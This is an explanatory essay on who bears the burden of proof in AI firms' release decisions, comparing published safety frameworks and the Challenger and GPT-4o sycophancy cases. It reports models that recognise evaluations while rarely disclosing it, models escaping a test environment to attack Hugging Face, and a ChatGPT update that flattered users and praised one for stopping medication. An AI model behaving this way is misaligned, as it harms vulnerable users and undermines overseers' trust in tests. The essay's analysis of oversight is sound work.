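# Who carries the burden of proof inside AI firms when risks cannot be quantified

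## What is the burden of proof in a release decision, and when can a risk not be quantified?

In law, the side with the burden of proof has to make the case, and it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Criminal courts put this burden on the prosecution, and drug regulators put it on the manufacturer, who has to show that a medicine works and is safe enough before selling it. Companies that build advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also face the question of who has to make the case each time they decide whether to train a model, use it in-house or release it. Some people at the firm want to go ahead, while others may want to wait because they fear that the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or could itself act against its developers' intentions. The firm tests for these dangers, but the results often give both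 sides arguments. If nobody can put a credible probability on serious harm, the decision depends a lot on which side has the burden of proof.

### Burden, standard and authority

People often confuse the burden of proof with the standard of proof and with decision authority. The standard of proof is how strong the case must be. English and American courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal trial, but in most civil trials "more likely than not" is enough. Decision authority is the power to decide whether the case has met the standard, which in a trial belongs to a judge or jury.

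Anthropic separates the burden of proof, the standard of proof and the authority to decide in its safety framework, the published policy in which a firm sets out which dangers it tests for and what it does if it finds them. One part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists recommendations for the whole industry. Once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, its developer "should make a strong argument" that individual users and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer therefore bears the burden, and the standard is a "strong argument". Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to have the authority to decide which arguments are adequate. It adds that it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally, so they describe the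 system it would like rather than the one it works under.

A release decision depends on who bears the burden of proof, how much evidence is enough, and who judges that evidence. A strict rule on one of these can obscure a lax rule on another. A firm may accept the burden of showing that its models are safe, but treat a lack of alarming test results as enough evidence. Or it may demand very strong evidence, but let the executive who promised the launch date decide whether the evidence is strong enough.

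### One set of results, two decisions

A firm with a default-deploy norm releases a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, while a firm with a default-hold norm waits until someone shows that the model is safe enough.

Heron is an invented model whose developer worries that it could help someone make biological weapons. It answers 80 of 100 written questions on handling dangerous viruses, about what a specialist would score. In a laboratory trial, 12 of 30 novices with access to Heron complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure, against 8 of 30 without it. This result is about equally consistent with Heron giving no help and with Heron doubling a novice's chances. Testers spend ten days trying to get around the filter that blocks dangerous questions and find one weakness. Engineers fix it, but nobody knows whether there are others.

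Under default-deploy, the staff who want to wait have to show that Heron is dangerous. The trial doesn't show that, and answering exam questions is very different from making a weapon, so the firm releases Heron. Under default-hold, the staff who want to launch have to show that Heron is safe enough. The trial doesn't show that either, and the filter had at least one hole, so the firm holds it back. Everyone has the same results in both cases and may even interpret them the same way.

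The default matters only when the evidence is inconclusive. If 28 of the 30 novices with Heron had succeeded, both norms would have led to a hold, and if Heron had failed nearly all the written questions, both would probably have led to a release. How often the evidence is inconclusive depends on the standard of proof, and a firm that requires near-certainty will find it inconclusive for almost every model.

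### Who pays for a mistake

Whichever side carries the burden of proof, a firm will sometimes release a dangerous model or hold back a safe one, and these two mistakes harm different people.

Much of the harm from a wrong release falls on outsiders. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the people best placed to reduce the risks have the wrong incentives. Holding a model back from the public removes only part of the danger, because outsiders can be harmed before any release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out in *AI models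 can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that thieves can steal a model from the firm's computers, employees can misuse it, and a model used inside the firm can pursue goals nobody intended.

Wrongly holding back a model hurts its would-be users, such as a hospital or a security team that could have worked better with it, but the firm loses first. It has spent the money to train the model and earns nothing from it, and a customer may sign with a rival in the meantime. These losses appear in the firm's accounts within a quarter or two. The expected loss from a wrong release appears there late or never. Accountants do not book a loss for a catastrophe that may not happen, so a dangerous model that nobody has yet exploited looks the same as a successful launch. If the catastrophe did happen, other people would bear most of the loss.

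An AI firm's accounts can favour launching even when nobody at the firm is reckless. Drug regulators have nearly the opposite incentive, because the public blames them when an approved drug kills people but seldom notices the patients who died waiting for a good one.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

If a firm had a trustworthy probability of serious harm, it could settle much of the release decision by setting a tolerable level of risk and checking whether the model exceeds it. The economist Frank Knight explained in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) why such a number may be missing. He used "risk" for cases in which people can work out the odds, either by calculation, as with dice, or from the records of many similar cases, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations so unlike any others that nobody can group them with similar cases and count the outcomes.

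Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives an example that mixes the two. You are about to roll a six-sided die but have seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. One in three of the faces you know has a star, so 1/3 is a fair guess for the chance of rolling one. But the evidence supports a star on just one of the six faces, which gives a "Belief" of 1/6, and rules out a star on only two, which gives a "Plausibility" of 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is due entirely to ignorance, and a single probability hides it. An expert who says "25%" might mean that a quarter of the evidence points to catastrophe and the rest points against it, or that there is hardly any evidence and the little there is happens to split one to three. Lohn thinks ignorance dominates in questions about AI catastrophe.

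Suppose you have agreed not to roll the die if a star is more likely than not, but you know only that the chance of a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. The burden of proof then determines whether you roll. Under default-deploy, the objectors have to show that a star is more likely than not. They can establish only a 1/6 chance, so you roll. Under default-hold, the people who want to roll have to show that a star is not more likely than not. They can't rule out a 4/6 chance, so you don't roll.

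A number can also be merely imprecise, which is a milder problem. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the records an insurer uses. The insurers still agree on the method, and more records would bring their estimates closer together. Uncertainty is deep when informed people cannot agree on probabilities, or on the model that would produce them. More data may not help much, because they disagree about what the data mean.

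### Why credible numbers are hard to get

Insurers estimate risk from past cases, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. People have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that deaths AI has already caused are no better guide, because there are too few to show a trend and they involve today's technology, while the worry is about later technology.

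A good theory can make it possible to quantify a risk that has no historical record. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid ending civilisation because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. For AI, the unknowns are technical progress and how governments and firms will respond to it, and there is no accepted theory of either.

Risks from cyberattacks are easier to quantify because attacks happen all the time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. Each model calculates an expected loss per year by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. If all four estimates are off by a factor of two in the same direction, the result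 is off by a factor of sixteen. For one ransomware scenario, nine security experts estimated how much AI would raise these quantities, and a language model did the same while playing the part of various experts. The two sets of answers implied increases in total risk that could differ more than tenfold. The human experts' estimates also spread further into the extremes as the hypothetical AI grew more capable, which is where a firm would most want to know the risk. Murray and colleagues defend publishing numbers because they let experts find the exact point on which they disagree, but advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet.

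Until a few years ago, tests of the model itself helped, because a model that failed a biology quiz was unlikely to be much use to a bioterrorist. But Anthropic (2026) reported in February, when it announced the third version of its policy, that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly. It can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the quick tests don't support a strong argument that the risk is high either. The firm calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It backed an extensive laboratory trial, a slower but better kind of study, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they end. Heron's developer would have the same problem, because a larger trial might settle the question about Heron only when the firm was about to launch the next model.

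A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic has since replaced. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. If a model can recognise tests, its good behaviour in them is weaker evidence that it will behave well afterwards. Apollo Research (2026), a laboratory that tests models for deception, expects the problem to become harder to detect, since more capable models will probably be better at hiding what they have noticed. It is also difficult to decide how much to discount a test result, because nobody knows how the model would have acted if it had suspected nothing.

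### How far apart the published estimates are

People still put numbers on such risks. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts estimated in May and June how likely it is that an AI catastrophe will, within five years, kill more than 10% of the people alive. The median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2030 was 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. By 2100, the medians were 2% and 10%. The assumed pace of progress changes the 2030 estimate about twelvefold, and the medians don't show how much the experts disagreed.

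The 272 experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave much higher figures. For 18 of the 24 risks, they saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if firms and governments carry on as they are. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average was 21.5%. But this survey counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something like democratic norms as a catastrophe, so the two surveys aren't comparable. The 21.5% has a confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4, which measures how precisely the survey estimated the panel's average opinion, not how well the panel knows the danger.

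The gap is wider among people chosen because they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute had 22 forecasters and specialists debate AI at length. The "concerned" group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12%. Much of the disagreement came down to worldview, according to *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), so this is deep uncertainty in the strict sense.

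Even precise versions of these figures would not tell a firm what to do about one model. They cover everyone's AI over years or decades, while a release decision depends on the difference that one release makes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. Anthropic still releases new models, which doesn't contradict his estimate but does suggest that such a number is little help in deciding whether to release one.

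### Does it help to refuse to estimate?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should disregard these numbers. They argue that without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only guess, and that the guesses vary widely. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median among forecasters with good track records was 0.38%.

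A thought experiment by Narayanan and Kapoor suggests that a track record would have to be very long to show whose estimates of rare events to believe. Two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, and the other never goes below a floor, ε, of 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. The two differ only on the small share of events whose true probability is below ε, so under a common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, their average scores are only about ε² apart. Chance shifts an average of N scores by roughly 1/√N, so an observer would need around 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, to tell the two apart. Real track records are far shorter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, written when 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had resolved,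 found that the experts and the practised forecasters were about equally accurate overall and that both groups had underestimated AI progress.

In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton place the burden of proof on people who want governments to restrict AI, saying they must justify their probabilities. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that everyone makes estimates, since calling a risk negligible is also an estimate, just a vaguer one. When Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, she asks by how much. She also defends forecasts of unusual events. The probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. That example is weaker than it looks, because wars have precedents and this question resolved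 within months, but her point about hidden estimates doesn't depend on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor confine their argument to public policy and allow that forecasts may help companies. They put the burden on the advocates of restriction because a state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A firm that delays its own model limits nobody's freedom in that way, so a different argument is needed to show who bears the burden inside the firm. Hickman's reply does apply to firms, because a firm that declines to estimate the danger still has to release the model or keep it back. Unless it has adopted a decision rule that needs no probability, it will end up following its default.

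## Who inside an AI firm can approve a release, and who can stop one?

If Heron's developer has a default-hold norm but the chief executive alone decides what is safe enough, the norm will stop only the releases that the chief executive doesn't consider safe enough. It therefore matters whether the staff who study the dangers can veto a release or can only give advice, which the decision-maker must hear but may reject.

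Firms describe who can approve or stop a release in their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight and conditions for halting development among the features the frameworks share. The frameworks differ a lot in who makes the final decision, and Anthropic and OpenAI give the most detail.

### Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer

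Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the main document behind a decision is the Risk Report. It covers how dangerous the firm's models are, which measures reduce the danger, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then check it for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments.

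The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for implementing the policy. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the firm's plans to develop or release models can go ahead. After approving the report, they send it to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with their decision and the internal comments. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. The board and the trust have to give their own approval only when the firm's case relies heavily on marginal risk, the danger its models add to that from rivals' models.

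The RSO has a lot of power for a safety official. The job includes approving development and deployment decisions, reviewing major contracts, making sure the policy has enough resources, and interpreting the policy where it is unclear. The RSO and the chief executive also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as RSO. A chief executive would probably find it harder to overrule a co-founder than an ordinary employee, but a co-founder also has a large stake in the firm's success.

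If the chief executive and the RSO must both approve a release, each has a veto. This is the natural reading, since approving deployment decisions is one of the RSO's listed duties. But Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if the two disagree, or who can appoint and dismiss the RSO. If the chief executive can replace an RSO who refuses to approve a model, that weakens the RSO's veto.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each new model. If it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. However, the policy requires drafting, criticism and joint approval for Risk Reports and has no matching procedure for these separate analyses. For a model released between reports, the main internal check is the RSO's general duty to approve deployment decisions.

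Many employees can see the reasoning after the decision has been made. At least 200 receive the final Risk Report without redactions, and everyone with regular clearance receives a lightly redacted version. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to give the full text to all regular-clearance staff. It narrowed the group because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing. Giving the full report to 200 people makes a bad result harder to hide, but objections can be heard before the decision only in the earlier round of internal criticism. Anthropic doesn't specify who takes part in that round or require the chief executive and the RSO to answer the criticisms, though it does pass them on to the board and the trust.

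In April, Anthropic authorised the trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the model may already be in use. These rules could soon change again, because the July version, 3.4, was the fifth in less than five months.

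### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies on the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of leaders from across the company. Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the SAG a report on what the model can do. The SAG judges whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that OpenAI defined in advance. If the SAG isn't sure, it can ask for slower, more thorough tests.

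A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. Staff describe the safeguards in a second report, and the SAG recommends deployment if it is confident they are good enough. Otherwise it can ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release. Formally, this puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch.

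The SAG only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", so it can't block a launch by taking too long to reach a view. Leadership appoints the SAG's members for renewable one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. OpenAI also wants the SAG's recommendations to reduce the risk with as little disruption to the company's work as possible.

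The SAG does make some decisions itself. It approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. It also decides in unclear cases whether the framework applies to a model, and a model outside the framework never needs a report on its safeguards.

The board oversees the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But a release doesn't need the board's approval in advance. If the directors step in after a launch, they can withdraw the model but cannot undo what people have already done with it.

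OpenAI may have changed how it gathers the evidence that the SAG sees. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that at the end of July the company disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and told Constantin that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, separate people are responsible for separate dangers. Constantin worries that no single team now sees the whole picture, which would make the SAG more important because it is where the assessments are combined. The dispute is about who prepares the evidence, and the SAG's power over a release is the same in both accounts.

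### Has OpenAI's 2026 revision changed who decides?

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. It did so because its models had escaped from a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and because early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's highest threshold, "Critical", in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new security, monitoring and alignment measures, but no change to the roles of the SAG, the chief executive or the board.

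OpenAI appears not to have published the revised framework by early December, so the 2025 division of powers probably still applies to releases. The company had kept that division in May, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with Californian and European law. That document refers readers to the 2025 appendix for details of who decides.

The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had become Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release under the Preparedness Framework. Four days earlier, the company had restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, once new safety and security requirements were in place. It didn't disclose who approved the restart or whether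 the SAG had recommended it.

### The six firms compared

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI publish less about who decides. Their entries in the table describe frameworks from 2025, which the firms may have revised since.

| Firm and date of rules | Who assesses | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can veto | If nobody objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal specialists | No named body; colleagues comment on the draft | Chief executive and RSO | Probably the RSO; the board and trust in marginal-risk cases | The chief executive and RSO must still approve the Risk Report |
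| OpenAI, April 2025 | Testing staff, then the SAG | SAG | Chief executive or a delegate | The board can reverse a decision; the SAG cannot | Leadership still makes the final decision |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Internal evaluators, with outside experts as needed | Unstated | An "appropriate corporate governance body" | That body | Above a critical capability level, the body must still accept the safety case |
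| Meta, 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | Unstated | A leadership team | No separate veto for safety staff | The leadership team must still approve |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Internal evaluators | Staff who submit a case for deployment | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Those executives | They must still approve the recommendation |
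| xAI, August 2025 | Unstated; "risk owners" handle particular dangers | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |

Microsoft is the most explicit in placing the burden of proof on the staff who recommend deployment. They must argue that they have reduced the risk enough and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Google DeepMind also requires an argument for safety, but only once a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels. Its framework does not specify how many of the people who judge that argument work on safety.

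At the five firms that name a decider, someone has to approve the release of a model that has reached a dangerous threshold, and a lack of objections isn't enough. The firms require much less below the threshold. If a model's scores stay under OpenAI's preset levels, for example, the SAG may conclude that the model lacks High capability and recommend no further action. Nobody then has to show that its safeguards would withstand an attack. Judging that a model has crossed a threshold can therefore shift the burden of proof from worried staff, who need evidence that the model is dangerous, to the launch team, which needs evidence that the safeguards work. At OpenAI, the SAG may have more influence over this judgement than over the later launch decision, where it advises.

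### Use inside the firm gets less scrutiny

Although a model can do harm before its release, most of these procedures concentrate on the moment when outsiders get access.

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires strong security during development for a model with High biological capability, but requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. For High cyber capability, it also requires safeguards against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards during development. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

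Anthropic reviews some internal uses of its models after they have begun, which may improve later decisions but can't stop the firm from starting the use under review. A Risk Report has to cover an internal model only if the firm concludes that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either from serious misalignment or from automating research. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that does large-scale research fully autonomously. Anthropic has up to 30 days after reaching that conclusion to publish an analysis, whereas the analysis of a much more capable public model is due at release. If the firm starts using such a model internally between two Risk Reports, the next report has to explain how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

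In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its review of safety cases to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

The Hugging Face attack exposed the gap at OpenAI, because it came from models in an internal test. The company had been monitoring the internal work it considered riskiest, but not all training runs and other uses in which models had access to tools. It has since introduced an emergency rule. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is default-hold with a very high standard of proof, and the staff who receive the alert can apply it without waiting for the chief executive.

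In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI argues that it should require structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a colleague would write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety argument and independently assesses the risk, and the training team would have to respond. The argument would then go to senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research head or vice-president, each of whom could veto the run.

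These guidelines would give OpenAI's head of safety more formal power over training a model than over releasing it. Any one reviewer could stop a training run, but the SAG could not stop a launch even if its members all agreed. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice in September and expected them to change. The source does not mention whether the chief executive could overrule a veto.

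By November, OpenAI had separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal uses that involve tools. Monitoring can catch a model misbehaving after the firm deploys it, but someone still has to decide whether to deploy it.

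### Where safety staff have a veto

OpenAI's training guidelines would give its head of safety the clearest veto of any safety official, but that veto doesn't cover releases. Anthropic's RSO comes closest to having a veto over releases, though the policy has no rule for settling a disagreement between the RSO and the chief executive. OpenAI's SAG, Meta's reviewers and the specialists who draft Anthropic's Risk Reports can give their views but can't block a release.

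Google DeepMind and Microsoft give someone the power to refuse a release, but safety staff have a veto only if they are appointed to that role. At Microsoft, the people who decide are at least executives whose job is AI governance, while the specialists below them can only advise. xAI leaves open whether safety staff have a veto.

Suppose the safety staff at Heron's developer think the trial with 30 novices leaves too much doubt, and the chief executive disagrees. Under OpenAI's release rules, the SAG could recommend against the launch and explain why, but the chief executive could accept the risk and launch anyway. The staff would then need the board to reverse the decision. Under Anthropic's rules, they would first have to persuade the RSO. If the RSO refused to approve the Risk Report, the natural reading of the policy is that the launch should stop. If the RSO sided with the chief executive,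 the staff's objections would still reach the board and the trust, but neither would ordinarily have to approve the launch.

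## What happens to a warning without numbers when the default is to launch?

Even when a firm's rules put the burden of proof on the people who want to launch, it can end up on the people who want to wait. The best-documented example is NASA's launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 against engineers' advice. Google's launch of its chatbot Bard in 2023 and an OpenAI update in 2025 were similar. Each time, people whose job was to judge the product thought something was wrong but had no figures to prove it, and the organisation went ahead.

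### Challenger

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal in time. The forecast for launch time was 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been 53°F, and soot had got past a seal on that flight.

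The engineer Roger Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that someone on the conference call had asked him to quantify his concern. "I had no data to quantify it," he testified, though he had been trying to get some since October. Someone else pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had leaked much more. But NASA judged the temperature data inconclusive, and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the commission that a lot of the data was inconclusive.

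Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, still recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a NASA manager, replied that he was "appalled", but added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's people asked for five minutes to confer in private and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and the managers recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

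By default, NASA held a launch until contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready to fly. A colleague of Boisjoly's said that the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe" that evening. Lund said he was used to convincing NASA that the rocket was ready, but found himself trying to prove that it wouldn't work. He testified that "the roles kind of switched" and that he didn't notice until days later.

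The standard of proof had also become impossible to meet. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the joints on Challenger held. An engineer who claimed the night before to have proof that cold joints fail would have been wrong about most of them. The danger was that one might fail, and no evidence available that night could have proved that one would.

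The witnesses gave all this testimony after the accident, when they had reason to distance themselves from the decision. Lund and Jerry Mason, the senior vice-president, remembered the managers' discussion as calm and rational, and Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. The managers also had some evidence for their decision, since O-rings had still sealed in tests after Thiokol cut large pieces out of them.

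### How a warning sign becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found in the archives that NASA had followed its own procedures in launching Challenger. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that she had expected to find misconduct. NASA's engineers could examine the seals only after a flight, and when they found damage they looked for the cause, made a fix and flew again. Because the shuttle kept coming back, they came to regard some damage as an acceptable risk, and each review started from what the last one had accepted.

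In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for what she describes, in a quotation given in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, as "an incremental descent into poor judgment". By January 1986, a NASA project manager had waived a formal launch restriction on the booster seals six times in a row, and the senior officials who approved Challenger's last flight had never heard of the restriction.

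Her account helps explain why the engineers lost. Every safe return counted as evidence for flying, while the worry about cold rested mostly on one flight. Her account also suggests that replacing reckless managers wouldn't have been enough, because the people who accepted the damage believed they had checked it.

The shuttle case differs from software in several ways. Nobody can recall a shuttle after ignition, but a software firm can try an update on a few users and withdraw it within a day or so. Launching can be a sensible way to get evidence as long as the harm is slow and reversible, though David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in 2026, argues that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). NASA also recovered its boosters and could see the soot, while a software firm sees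 only what it has decided to measure. A tester who merely feels that a chatbot is behaving oddly has far less to present than Thiokol's engineers, who could name the part, the way it might fail and a temperature limit.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT for most users. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too much. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. In one exchange described in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), ChatGPT said it was proud of a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls.

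During training, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The firm thinks that this and other changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, so training on their ratings can make a model more agreeable.

OpenAI then ran automated tests of the update's maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results looked good. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for some other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release.

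No test in OpenAI's launch process measured sycophancy, even though the company's published rules for its models already discouraged it and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Such a test was feasible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that Anthropic had built one in 2022.

The next evidence came from A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users and compare the results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, and four told them that one candidate, HH, stood out. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. But OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the firm was partly judging the model by the same kind of approval it had trained it to win. A model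 could therefore do well in these tests because it was sycophantic.

Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some thought its behaviour felt "slightly off". Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding. In that case, some staff had identified the problem before the launch.

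OpenAI describes its choice as whether to withhold the update despite good results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched because the trial users had liked the model. With the choice framed this way, the testers had to justify a delay. If the default had been to hold, the launch team would have had to explain why good results were enough when no test covered what the testers had noticed.

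Other users complained immediately. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. But the version it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, and was one of the "last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had just described as such. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. The firm accepted a harm it couldn't measure in order to keep those measurable gains.

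It isn't clear how much damage HH did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of these people died. But the reporters don't tie the cases to HH, which was in wide use for only a few days.

### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

OpenAI concluded that launching had been "the wrong call". It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to stop a launch. It also said it would "commit to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good.

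By October 2025, OpenAI had created tests for emotional reliance and for conversations about mental health, and in November it described both as part of its safety review before deployment. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.1 Instant, released that month, did slightly worse on the mental-health test than the October model, though better than the August one. A slight drop may not justify a hold, but the launch shows that OpenAI didn't treat every decline as disqualifying.

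The commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

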